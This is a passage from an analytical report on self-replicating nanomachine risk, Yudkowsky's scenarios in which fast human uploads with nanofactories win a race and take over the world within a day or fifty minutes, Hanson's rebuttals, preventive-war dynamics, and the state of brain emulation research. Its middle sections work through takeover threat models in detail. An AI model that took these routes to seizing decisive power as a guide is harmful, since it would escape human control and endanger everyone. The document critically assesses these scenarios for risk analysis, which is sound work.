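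Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, argued for large, self-contained factories under central control. The tools inside would be harmless on their own. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, compares such a tool to a light bulb removed from its socket.

To live outdoors, a replicator would need much more. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix and Treder founded, listed five capabilities that it would have to fit into one tiny package:

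- It has to move through its surroundings.
- It needs a shell that keeps out ultraviolet light and unwanted chemicals.
- It has to carry a complete set of plans and a computer to follow them.
- It has to break down whatever it finds into usable materials.
- It has to build a copy of itself from those materials.

A factory tool needs only part of the fifth capability, fabrication. Adding the other four would make it bigger, slower and harder to design, with no benefit to the manufacturer. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology therefore concluded that developing molecular manufacturing carried no risk of creating grey goo by accident.

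An accident is still possible, since somebody could build a nearly free-living machine for another purpose, such as cleaning up pollution or hunting hostile replicators, and then lose control of it. Freitas thought the greatest near-term risk might come from a simpler machine that lived on one uniform material, such as road asphalt or tyre rubber. Regular inspection and cleaning might control it. Any such accident would follow years of deliberate work on a free-living machine, so it is the least likely of the three dangers.

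Deliberate release is harder to rule out, because no known law of physics seems to forbid such a machine. The Center thought it would have almost no military or commercial value and little value to terrorists, but that someone might use it for blackmail. It also worried about hobbyists, since some people release computer viruses just to see them spread.

Phoenix and Drexler thought weapons were a more serious concern than free-living replicators, because weapons would be easier to build and would attract more investment. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that talk of runaway machines had drawn attention away from strategic competition. His argument is persuasive, because a military that can order a million guided missiles has little use for airborne replicators that would also block sunlight over its own country.

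### Machines that can copy only part of themselves

Self-replication comes in degrees. Yudkowsky pointed out that a machine might make 25%, 90% or 99% of its own parts and still need somebody to supply an expensive computer chip. As long as it does, the supply of chips limits growth. Suppose there is one nanofactory at first, and each factory can copy itself in a day, but every copy needs a chip and only 1,000 chips arrive each day. The number of factories doubles daily for the first ten days, reaching about 1,000, and then grows by at most 1,000 a day. After 30 days there are about 21,000 factories, compared with about a billion if there were no shortage of chips.

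*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes an early proposal in which tiny robot arms on two facing surfaces would build more arms, so their number would go from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on. But the arms would need ready-made parts, as well as power and instructions from outside. Growth would stop if the operators cut off any of these or the surfaces filled up.

Machines that make everything themselves from purified chemicals would probably come next, and machines that can use dirt or leaves would come last, if at all. So warning signs should appear well before anybody could release a free-living replicator, unless the work was secret.

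### Watching for replicators and stopping them

Freitas recommended continuous infrared monitoring of the Earth's surface from satellites, and he thought the first systems could use ordinary technology. A growing hot spot might reveal replicators long before the whole planet warmed. Slower replicators would give off too little heat to detect this way, so monitors would also have to examine samples of soil, sea and air.

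He proposed clearing gray dust from the air with small flying robots that would spread extremely fine nets and would not copy themselves. A million launch sites around the world would each release 88 kg of these robots, which together could sweep the whole atmosphere once in about a day. With only 3.5 hours' warning, the defenders would still be sweeping when the dust reached full density, but they could catch up afterwards because the dust would no longer be doubling.

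Freitas thought defenders had some advantages in general. They can build and place their machines in advance, and destroying a complicated machine takes less time and energy than building one. He estimated that defenders can hold a population of replicators steady if

mass of defenders ≥ (time to find and disable one replicator / its copying time) × mass of replicators

If a defender takes 100 seconds to deal with a machine that needs 1,000 seconds to copy itself, the defenders need only a tenth of the replicators' mass. Finding each replicator could take most of those 100 seconds, so the advantage depends on good detection.

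Good detection could mean very intrusive monitoring. Freitas calculated that defenders would need about 10²¹ microscopic monitors, using ten gigawatts of power, to check every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that Bill Joy, a computer scientist and critic of nanotechnology, found such a shield so dangerous that he couldn't imagine anybody deploying it. Jacobstein grants that attackers might make a defence system attack what it protects, as the body does in an autoimmune disease. He recommends several layers of protection and frequent improvements.

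### Guidelines and bans

In 2000, Joy proposed that society give up the most dangerous technologies. Hughes (2007) reports in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that the campaign group ETC later called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. Freitas and Merkle answered that a ban would fail, and would slow down responsible groups working on defences more than anyone else. Jacobstein similarly argued that a ban that is 99.99% effective would still leave the other 0.01% free to build the technology.

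Freitas instead proposed a narrow ban on free-living artificial replicators, with an exception for software simulations. Phoenix and Drexler also wanted to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-copying machine. Since useful manufacturing doesn't need such machines, a ban would hinder industry very little, and inspectors who found one would not have to work out whether it had a peaceful use.

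The Foresight Institute, a group that promotes nanotechnology, began writing safety guidelines at a workshop in California in 1999. The rules in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* say that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural environment. They also suggest several safeguards:

- The machine depends on an artificial "vitamin" or fuel that doesn't exist in nature.
- It carries no complete set of plans, and waits for instructions that its operators broadcast.
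- If it does carry plans, it encrypts them so that any copying error turns them into nonsense, which prevents it from evolving.
- It stops working after a fixed date.
- It keeps a record of the copies it makes.

These controls would work well against accidents. A machine that lacks both its vitamin and its instructions cannot spread, even if a worker carries it outside. But an attacker would leave the controls out, and Jacobstein accepts that a skilled and determined person could get around most of them.

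The guidelines are voluntary, but recombinant DNA research offers an encouraging precedent. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules for it in the 1970s, and privately funded laboratories continued to submit their plans for review even though they didn't have to. Nanotechnology attracted less official interest. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines and their release into nature, but the final law required only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible.

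### What fast emulations would change

Emulations would do little to make an accident more likely, unless they were careless enough to build free-living replicators. They could make an attack easier to prepare, since combining the five capabilities is largely a design problem, at least for a project that already has a nanofactory. They could also design sensors, nets and other defences faster, but faster design would help an attacker more. An attacker needs one working design and a small quantity of machines, which then make the rest. A defender has to install equipment all over the world before the attack, and thinking faster does little to speed up installation.

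A nanofactory would help manufacture the nets and robots in Freitas's plan, which weigh 88,000 tonnes. If a 1 kg factory could double its capacity every day, it would reach that mass in about four weeks, given enough materials and power. The defenders would then have to deliver the equipment to a million sites, which would require permission from nearly every country.

Once an attack began, defenders could use emulations to work out how the replicators functioned. In 3.5 hours, an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would have nearly five months to think, while one running at five times would have less than a day. Either could send new instructions to equipment already in place.

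Emulations might also be less reluctant to release replicators that eat living matter because, unlike biological people, they don't need it for food or air. They would still need power stations, cables and spare parts, and perhaps biological workers to look after them.

Faster emulations would also leave society less time to prepare. The Foresight guidelines took seven years to go from the first workshop to a sixth draft, and a worldwide monitoring system would probably take longer. At five times human speed, emulations would probably need a decade or more to develop nanofactories, which leaves time for both guidelines and monitoring. At a thousand times human speed, they might need only a few years, and governments might not start work on either until they had seen a machine that could copy itself.

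## Why a short lead could decide a race between upload projects

Less time to prepare is also a problem between rival governments, because the first to finish may leave the others no chance to catch up. *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on nanotechnology and uploads, describes races won by a day or by fifty minutes. Such short leads decide very little today, but they might matter if a project could produce its own machines, energy and researchers, because it could then improve all of them without waiting for anyone else.

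### Owning the supply chain

Yudkowsky noted that people have long used computers to design better computers, yet no country or company has turned an early lead into control of the world. He thought dependence on suppliers was part of the reason. Engelbart, the inventor of the mouse, could improve his own software, but he had to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a power company, and he couldn't make either cheaper.

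A project's costs fall much faster if it makes more of what it uses. Suppose a project cuts the cost of everything it makes itself by 10% a month. If a quarter of its costs are in-house, its total costs fall by 18% in a year. If all of them are in-house, they fall by 72%, and it can put the savings into more research.

A project with a mature nanofactory could make nearly everything it needed, since the nanofactory could produce solar cells, computers and more nanofactories from common materials. Yudkowsky argued that if somebody sent a modern computer back to 1950, even the Soviet Union could not use it to take over the world, because nobody there could build the factories that make its chips. A nanofactory with a library of designs might be enough to take over the world. He thought that if a single upload lived inside the nanofactory, the world might end in about five minutes.

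### Why nanotechnology alone may not be enough

He then imagined a hundred groups working on replicators, with one succeeding a week before the rest. A week is a long time for machines that double quickly, but the winner would still have to design weapons or surveillance machines before it could govern anyone. Self-copying would also develop gradually, so by the time one country's machines could copy themselves from materials found outdoors, other countries would have machines that copied themselves from purified chemicals. The nuclear powers would also still have missiles, which would deter a country with crude nanotechnology.

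Yudkowsky accepted that nanotechnology might develop gradually in many countries at once, mainly because design and debugging would stay slow. He still expected such a world to be less stable than ours. Today a laboratory that announces a 50% better battery may need years to get it into production, if it ever does. With nanofactories, a country could put the battery into all its weapons within minutes, and rival defence chiefs would have about as long to work out the consequences.

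### A one-day lead

Emulations could also speed up the design work. In the essay's main scenario, nanofactories and extremely fast "nanocomputers" already exist when several states race to upload researchers. One state succeeds a day before its rivals, whose uploads still suffer seizures and memory faults and so can't do research. The winner's uploads also have faults, but they are sane enough to start repairing themselves.

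The uploads begin at 10,000 times human speed. They raise this to 100,000 times in the first hour and a million times in the second, then start working to make themselves more intelligent.

| Part of the day | Speed-up factor | Subjective time |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | 10,000 | 1.1 years |
| Second hour | 100,000 | 11 years |
| Remaining 22 hours | 1,000,000 | 2,510 years |

The total is about 2,500 years. If the uploads had stayed at 10,000 times human speed, they would have had only 27.

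The rivals will not stay that far behind for long, though. Suppose their uploads start working a day later and improve in exactly the same way, and that no project exceeds a millionfold speed-up.

| Hours since the leader started | Leader's subjective years | Rivals' subjective years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2,640 | 1.1 | 2,300 to 1 |
| 26 | 2,750 | 12.5 | 220 to 1 |
| 48 | 5,260 | 2,520 | 2 to 1 |

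By the end of the second day, the rivals have done about half as much thinking as the leader. Unless greater intelligence extends its lead, the leader has to use its advantage almost immediately. *'Winning' AI Arms Races* raises the same difficulty for designed AI, since winning may do little good if the winner then stands by while the losers catch up.

How much the leader could build in a day depends on how fast its factories copy themselves. Phoenix and Treder thought a nanofactory might need hours or days. A one-kilogram factory that doubles every hour grows to nearly 17,000 tonnes in 24 hours, but one that doubles once a day reaches two kilograms. Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed this in the comments on the essay. Hanson asked whether the scenario assumed a doubling time of much less than a day. Yudkowsky answered that he was thinking of computers the project already had. A cubic metre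 of nanocomputers and a megawatt of electricity, he guessed, would run all the uploads it needed. (With H100s, a megawatt would not cover the arithmetic for one emulation at ordinary speed.)

His answer explains how the research could happen so fast, but the leader would still have to make weapons and get them where they were needed.

### A fifty-minute lead

In the essay's second scenario, every state has working uploads running at 10,000 times human speed. One state discovers how to make its uploads think 50% faster, and the others make the same discovery fifty minutes later.

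In fifty minutes, uploads running at 10,000 times human speed experience 0.95 subjective years. The leader's uploads, now running at 15,000 times human speed, experience about 1.4. Yudkowsky supposed that they use the extra half-year to find two more improvements of 50% each. They then run at 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, times their original speed, while the rivals have only just reached 1.5 times. Over the next fifty minutes, the leader's uploads do 3.2 years of work and the rivals' do 1.4.

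The gap keeps widening only if improvements stay about as easy to find, which is also uncertain in Shulman's growth equation. It also depends on whether the leader keeps its discovery secret. Yudkowsky noted that the leading state could publish its methods and let everyone join in. But it would have to trust that no other state was hiding a way to run uploads ten times faster still, since that state could pull far ahead within the first day.

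### The same leads at five times human speed

Yudkowsky did not expect this future because he thought an unfriendly AI would come first. He called it "a wrong turn" and warned that any of the story's many details could be wrong. He also wrote that the scenario would not happen if the first accurate uploads ran slowly, for example at a hundredth of human speed.

Good engineering could get at most about five times human speed from present chips, which is much closer to that slow case than to the fast one.

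| Lead | Subjective time at 10,000 times human speed | Subjective time at five times |
|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 0.95 years | 4 hours |
| One day | 27 years | 5 days |
| One year | 10,000 years | 5 years |

A 50% improvement found fifty minutes early would give the leader two extra hours of thinking, barely enough time to read the test results. To gain 27 subjective years, the project would have to be five and a half years ahead. It also could not repeat the two tenfold jumps in speed. Someone else's factory would have to make any better chip it designed, and the factory's owner might sell the same chip to the project's rivals.

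A lead of a year or more could still be valuable at this speed, especially for research that needs few experiments. But rivals would have months to notice it, copy the methods, hire away the staff or steal the emulation itself. Copying 2.7 petabytes, one of the memory estimates given earlier, would take 25 days over a ten-gigabit-per-second link. The improved program would be far smaller and so quicker to steal.

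### Hanson on self-sufficiency

Years before this debate, Hanson argued in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999) that futurists expect far too much self-sufficiency. Our ancestors lived in small tribes that made nearly everything they used. Modern people are rich because they specialise and trade, and goods in a shop may contain parts and materials from many distant places. Hanson suspected that futurists still picture such tribes when they imagine space colonies, home nanofactories or a small group whose inventions let it take over the world.

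In his view, the takeover story requires two conditions. Progress in some field must depend only on advances in that field, so that a few researchers can keep producing them, and that progress alone must be enough to dominate everyone else. He wrote that no technology so far had met both conditions. In the past, regions that were cut off from others grew more slowly.

Hanson also thought people confused precise control of atoms with fully automatic manufacturing. By his figures, manufacturing was then about 15% of the economy, and manufacturing equipment about 5%. Nanotechnology would directly cheapen only the equipment. To make the rest of manufacturing cheap, a single machine would also have to handle quality control, waste and breakdowns, which he thought would take far better AI than existed then.

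An upload project could address that last point by having its emulations do the supervising. Yudkowsky observed in the 2008 discussion that automating one step of a process gains little while people still do the others. To an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed, a one-minute wait for a human technician would feel like a week. Emulations could remove such waits without anyone designing an AI, although they would need robots fast enough to work with them.

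Hanson replied that even fully automatic production need not be local. Different groups might each automate one kind of production and ship parts to one another. Yudkowsky pointed out that computers rarely divide work this way. Most do their own calculations on general-purpose chips, even though faster specialised processors exist elsewhere and sending data is very cheap. Hanson doubted that anyone could tell whether manufacturing would be local or divided among groups.

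In *Whither Manufacturing?*, a post from the following week, Hanson explained why large plants often outcompete small ones. When a plant processes bulk materials, its output grows with its volume, while its cost grows more like its surface area. A plant with a thousandth of the output costs about a hundredth as much, so each unit costs ten times more. This rule might not apply to a nanofactory, because very small machines handle more material for their weight. But Hanson's broader claim that local production has drawbacks as well as benefits still holds.

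Those costs matter less to a group that is mainly trying to win. A government will pay ten times the market price to make its own chips if doing so keeps its work secret. Hanson conceded in 1999 that a high degree of self-sufficiency was physically possible, and asked whether people would think it worth the cost. Some groups would think so if they were racing for control of the world.

Hanson's point about outside research also depends on speed. Suppose a project produces 5% of the research it relies on and gets the rest from other people. If its researchers speed up fivefold, its total progress rises by 20%. If they speed up ten-thousandfold, it rises about 500-fold, provided their work can replace what the outsiders would have done. So Hanson is probably right about slow emulations, but a group of very fast ones could manage with little outside help, except for things it couldn't make itself.

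James Miller suggested that Hanson and Yudkowsky were partly talking about different periods, with Hanson describing the time after the first emulations appear and Yudkowsky the time starting about a day before an intelligence explosion. If the explosion comes many years after the first emulations, each could be right about his own period.

### When people expect a war

Hanson's more urgent worry was how people talked about new technology. In *Total Tech Wars*, he wrote that anyone can describe a new technology as a war, because some people always gain more from it than others. A total war, he wrote, "exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". A group that believes its rivals want total victory will refuse to share anything, tolerate little dissent at home and put every resource into getting ahead, which gives its rivals good reason to do the same.

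He thought emulation was the largest disruption he could foresee, and he described how it might go badly. If scanning and brain modelling are ready long before computers are cheap, emulations will replace workers gradually as prices fall. But if the last breakthrough in modelling comes when computers are already very cheap, one group could suddenly become enormously rich. This second case is a hardware overhang, in which computing power builds up before the software able to use it exists. A group that believed it was at war might spend that wealth on an overwhelming military advantage.

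Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "total war". He preferred "winner take all", meaning that the technology gives one party the option of taking control, whatever that party then decides to do. He distinguished three cases:

- Progress is smooth enough that nobody can dominate, even if nobody shares.
- One party can pull ahead and dominate if the others keep secrets, but not if everyone shares.
- Progress comes in such large jumps that one party gets the option of taking over even if everyone has been sharing.

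He argued that the expectation of a war can bring about the outcome people fear only in the middle case. He placed nanotechnology in that case and designed AI in the third. Emulation also seems to fit the middle case, at least until emulations can greatly improve their own intelligence, because the fifty-minute lead matters only if the leader keeps its discovery secret.

*Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that when the United States built stealth bombers, its enemies had planes that were slightly less stealthy, but when it built nuclear weapons, they had nothing similar. The first sane emulation might seem as big an advance as nuclear weapons, because an emulation that has constant seizures is useless for research. But if the sane one costs 40 times as much as a human professional, rivals lose little by getting theirs a year later.

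### Attacking before the breakthrough

A country could go to war over an upload project that would never have given anyone control of the world. Yudkowsky asked what would happen to nuclear deterrence if American intelligence believed that Russia was a year away from self-replicating nanotechnology, or if Russia believed the same about America.

Suppose a leader thinks a rival's project has a 50% chance of ending her country's independence. She expects that bombing the project would certainly stop it, but with a 20% chance of starting a ruinous war. If she thinks losing independence and fighting that war would be equally bad, she will attack, even if the project's real chance of success is 1%.

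Recent papers have studied this danger in races to build AI. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, considers the motives of gaining the expected advantages and denying them to a rival. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about what makes a race dangerous. Sarah Kreps fears a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone else is, and thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage fears that speed leads competitors to neglect safety.

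In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about a technology matter more than what it can really do. A country that expects to lose everything may start a war it will probably lose, as Japan did in 1941. Such a country could attack laboratories, data centres, chip factories, power stations or the researchers themselves. Sabotage and cyberattacks would be especially hard to deter, because the victim might not know whom to punish. Mueller also suggests that China might hold back because it might prefer to let America lead, then copy its work and put it to better use.

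The belief that a one-day lead could decide the race would make all of this worse. Leaders who expect to have no time to respond after a rival's breakthrough would have to act before it, perhaps before anyone knows whether the rival's method works. An emulation project would also be an easy target, since a single emulation fills a computer as large as the biggest scientific machines. RAND's AGI Rideout proposal is meant to reduce the fear of losing such a race by making the country better able to withstand a rival's advances.

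Political scientist James Fearon thinks the fear is exaggerated for nuclear powers. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear state, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores at nearly the same moment, with a plan it couldn't test in advance. Disabling the state's communications would work only temporarily. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't help much, because the threatened state could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities.

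Fearon also argues that an idea for a weapon is worth little until people have built factories to make it and trained soldiers to use it. Nanofactories and emulated soldiers would greatly shorten that delay, so this argument is weaker against Yudkowsky's scenario. His point about submarines is stronger. The leader's uploads could spend 2,500 subjective years planning a search, but one day would give the search machines little time to cross the oceans.

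### What a decisive short lead requires

For a short lead to settle the race, all of the following would have to be true.

| Condition | In the one-day scenario | With emulations on 2026 hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Working emulations run thousands of times faster than people | Nanocomputers make this possible | Five times is about the limit |
| Large improvements keep coming | Two tenfold gains in speed within two hours | Memory and communication limit further gains |
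| The research needs little outside time | Assumed | Partly true for research on emulation itself |
| The project can make what it needs within the lead | Nanofactories supply it | Chips and power plants take years to build |
| Rivals cannot copy the gains in time | One day leaves little time for theft | Months give them many chances |
| The leader can disarm its rivals before they catch up | Yudkowsky leaves the method open | Nuclear weapons still deter it |
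| The leader uses its advantage, and nobody attacks first | Depends on the people involved | Depends on the people involved |

The seven conditions are not independent. If they were, and each had an even chance, all seven would hold less than 1% of the time. But mature nanotechnology would supply both the fast computers and the factories, and it would make new weapons much quicker to produce. A project that got the first sane upload today would therefore meet hardly any of the conditions, but in a world full of nanofactories it would meet several at once.

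## How far off human emulation is, and what AI changes

Nobody is close to a working human upload. The largest finished brain map is of a fruit fly, which has about 166,000 neurons in its brain and nerve cord, compared with 86 billion in a human brain. No program can yet do everything a fly can do.

To emulate a brain, as Hanson described in 1994, a project has to read that brain's wiring and learn the rules by which neurons respond and change. Everyone's wiring is different, so each new emulation needs its own scan. The rules are probably similar from one person to the next, so researchers could learn most of them once and reuse them.

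Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed progress on both tasks in five species. The table combines their findings with newer results.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded cell by cell | Best models so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | All of it, in about ten animals | About half the neurons | Crawling and other basic behaviour |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | One scan, with proofreading unfinished in 2025 | About 80% of the brain | Short-term predictions of activity |
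| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | All of it, in both sexes | Parts of the brain | Feeding, grooming, steering |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 1/450 of the brain | Up to a million neurons | The cortex, without learning |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Small groups of neurons | The whole brain, with mostly guessed wiring |

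### Reading the wiring

To map a brain's wiring, researchers usually cut the dead tissue into extremely thin slices and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, but it sometimes splits one neuron in two or joins two together, and people have to find and fix these mistakes. According to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026), this proofreading took 33 person-years for the first version of FlyWire, a map of a female fly's brain.

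The newest fly map came out in September 2026, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date. It covers a male fly's brain and its nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so modellers can now trace signals from the brain most of the way to the muscles.

A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly's, and each one branches much more. Max Schons, a doctor who led the project behind Zanichelli and colleagues' report, writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that proofreading a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. He cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that mapping a whole mouse brain would require running twenty electron microscopes for about five years, at a cost of $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion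 to $21 billion.

New methods have since made that estimate look too high. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells it to about twenty times its original size, which lets ordinary light microscopes pick out synapses. The nonprofit E11 Bio gives each neuron its own combination of proteins and stains them with coloured antibodies, which makes neighbouring neurons easier to tell apart. Google's PATHFINDER is a neural network that has learned what real neurons look like and rejects implausible joins. Schons says it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold, which would cut the Wellcome Trust's proofreading bill to between $90 million and $260 million. He now thinks researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for between $100 million and a few hundred million dollars.

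Nobody has emulated a human brain yet. The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue covers a cubic millimetre and contains more than half a billion connections, according to Princeton University (2025). The team also recorded the neurons' activity while the living mouse watched video clips. A newer project aims to map the mouse hippocampus, which Google's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds* puts at 2% to 3% of the brain. The US government programme BRAIN CONNECTS is working towards maps of the whole mouse brain and the whole human brain. But NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* specifies a lower resolution for the human map, which would presumably leave out the individual synapses that an emulation needs.

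Mapping a human brain at full resolution is a far bigger job. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images alone would fill 1 to 1.4 billion terabytes. With PATHFINDER, a person can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that rate, proofreading a mouse brain would take around 3,300 working years, and a human brain about nine million. So a human map is practical only if software does nearly all the proofreading. Schons reports that many experts expect this soon.

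The imaging would still take an enormous amount of equipment. The 2026 memo that estimated how many chips an emulation needs also estimated that a human scan with today's electron microscopes would take 190,000 microscope-years and roughly $100 billion. A good expansion method might need 16,000 microscope-years and around $4 billion, but nobody has yet combined the fast optics and tissue preparation it would require. A project using this method could finish in a year if it bought 16,000 microscopes.

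All these methods destroy the brain. MRI can scan a living person, but its finest detail is about a tenth of a millimetre, several thousand times too coarse to tell synapses apart.

### Learning the rules

A wiring map lacks much of the information an emulation needs. It shows how many synapses connect two neurons, but Mineault points out that it does not give their exact strength, the delay before a signal arrives, or the electrical properties of each cell. Modellers have to guess these or find them by experiment.

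Biologists have good equations for how a neuron responds to a signal within milliseconds, and reasonable ones for how a synapse weakens or strengthens over a few seconds. They know far less about the changes that take hours or days, when synapses form, disappear or gain lasting strength. Most brain models leave out these slower changes, which depend on genes, hormones, sleep and stress.

That is a serious gap for the argument about danger. An emulation with fixed synapses might hold a sensible conversation for a minute, but it could not remember the experiment it ran that morning. The nearest human comparison is Henry Molaison, whose surgeons removed most of his hippocampus in 1953. He kept many old memories and could chat normally, but he forgot new people and events almost at once. Written notes would help the emulation only a little, as they would the frequently reset copies in Shulman's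 superorganisms.

The slow rules are hard to study because researchers would have to watch individual synapses in a living brain for days, and the methods that show every synapse work only on dead tissue. Researchers can instead grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them, and destroy them at different times to see what has changed. Nobody knows how many of these measurements are needed. By the memo's estimate, a million would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

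Recording a whole brain in action would help, but Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody has recorded at least 95% of the neurons in any animal's brain, even a worm's. The best optical methods take about 20 readings a second from each of a million mouse neurons, or 20 million in total. Schons estimates that a human brain would need 17.2 trillion readings a second, 860,000 times as many.

He therefore expects modellers of large brains to infer how cells behave from their structure and chemistry. They would learn to do this on small animals, by recording neural activity and mapping the wiring in the same individual. One team has recorded about 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva and then scanned its brain, at a cost of more than $10 million since 2019. Schons calls the approach speculative and says surprisingly few people are exploring it.

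### What the virtual flies can do

In March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. The company said it had "uploaded" a fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account of how the virtual fly works.

The virtual fly's brain is a published model with about 140,000 simple neurons and 50 million connections. When the virtual leg touches sugar, the program activates the sugar-sensing neurons, and activity spreads along the wiring. Every 15 milliseconds, the program reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body, of which a real fly has more than a thousand. It uses these readings to make separate walking software, which engineers trained to imitate real flies, speed up, turn or groom. The visual system has little effect on what the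 fly does, and the model largely lacks learning, hormones and hunger.

Two weeks later Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues showed that a virtual fly's ability to walk proves little about the brain model controlling it. They connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained the connection between them until the fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes other neuroscientists who suspect that a random network could also make the fly walk. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed that his company's fly was not a full copy.

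After the male fly map came out, people posted videos of fly brains playing computer games. Mineault looked at the code where he could find it and concluded that most of the demonstrations don't use the fly's wiring in any important way. The maker of one said his fly had trained on a single song and could not play others.

A model that a Janelia Research Campus team presented in November 2026 is more convincing. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the team linked the wiring to each of the fly's 96 leg muscles and to thousands of bristles and other sensors. When the researchers prompted the virtual fly to turn, certain neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern like the one in living flies. Activating those neurons while the virtual fly walked forward made it turn. These experiments test the model's neural activity as well as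 its movement, and a worm's brain in a fly's body would probably fail them.

Flies are also an easy case for emulation. Their brains differ little from one fly to another, and Mineault notes that wiring determines much of what they do, whereas learning shapes much more of a mammal's cortex. A fly model that leaves out learning can still feed and groom, but a human model couldn't do a scientist's job without it.

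### Doubts that emulation will work at all

Critics often point to the worm C. elegans, whose wiring biologists published in 1986. Forty years later, nobody has a faithful emulation of its 300 or so neurons. Schons answers that the worm is hard to record because its head swings so quickly as it crawls. The best recordings of a freely moving worm capture less than a third of its neurons. So the failure may reflect missing data, and a larger animal that keeps still could be easier to emulate. Even so, forty years is a long time to spend on 300 neurons, and other animals may also be hard to record for reasons of their own.

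It is also uncertain how much detail an emulation needs. Schons mentions that an accurate neuron model may need hundreds of molecular measurements per cell, instead of a few. If so, today's scans omit most of the necessary data, and researchers might discover this only after destroying a volunteer's brain. A living brain can adapt to damage, and people usually stay recognisably themselves through illness, but an emulation may be unable to adapt.

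Some philosophers object to emulation on principle. John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that a simulated brain would understand nothing, just as a simulated fire burns nothing down. If he was right, an upload would not be a person. That would matter to anyone considering being uploaded, but much less to people threatened by an upload, since a weapon design works whether or not its designer understood it.

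Roger Penrose's objection would rule out the danger too. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), he argued that mathematicians can see truths that no fixed set of rules could prove, so the brain must use a physical process that computers can't simulate. If he was right, an emulation would not think as the original did. Few neuroscientists accept this argument, and nobody has found such a process. AI systems can also now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. That doesn't refute Penrose's logical argument, but it makes it harder to believe that serious mathematics needs something computers lack.

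### Forecasts

Schons expects a good emulation of a fly or a zebrafish larva within three to eight years, if somebody spends about $100 million collecting the data. His later forecasts depend on that emulation succeeding.

| First convincing emulation | Schons's optimistic estimate | His error bars |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | About $1 billion, in the 2030s | Up to ten times the cost and ten years later |
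| Human | Tens of billions of dollars, by the late 2040s | Up to ten times the cost and 20 to 50 years later |

For a human, that range extends almost to 2100. The lower cost also assumes that prices keep falling. Schons calculates that the wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion at today's prices. The Allen Institute, where one of his co-authors works, also thinks human emulation is probably a few decades away.

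He also expects the first emulations to be generic, because modellers will have to combine measurements from many brains to get enough data. The result will not have any one person's memories or character. The takeover scenarios require emulating a particular person, such as a loyal officer or brilliant engineer, so they would become possible even later. A generic emulation that could learn might be trained for a job, but its owners would have to raise and educate it first.

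More funding could bring these dates forward. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. A government that treated emulation as a weapons programme could employ many times that number, though training them would take years.

The memo instead addresses how long emulation would take if AI could already do all the thinking, assuming spending of around $10 billion.

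| Step | Time | What AI cannot hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the rules | 3 to 12 months | Each batch of neurons takes one to three months to mature |
| Test the method on mice | 2 to 4 months | Somebody has to scan a brain, then compare the emulation's behaviour with a mouse's |
| Scan and build a human | 2 to 4 months | Preparing the tissue takes weeks, and imaging needs tens of thousands of microscopes |

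These add up to between seven and twenty months. The memo describes six months as very optimistic and more than a year as realistic, since a fault at any step could mean repeating it. These estimates exclude the long trial that would show whether the emulation stays sane and keeps its values. Schons also doubts that AI would speed up the work as much as people expect, because the work involves dozens of sequential steps and much of the skill is in handling tissue.

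### Why designed AI will probably come first

At the end of 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics and writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. It is still unreliable at open-ended research, but it is much closer to doing a scientist's job than any brain model is.

Hanson's case for emulation in 1994 was that engineers could copy a mind without understanding how it works. Machine learning turned out not to require that understanding either, because engineers can train a large network on text, images and practice tasks without knowing how it produces its answers. Training requires only chips and data, while emulation also needs microscopes, chemicals and a brain. Most people who have compared the two therefore expect AI that can do human-level research to arrive before the first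 human emulation.

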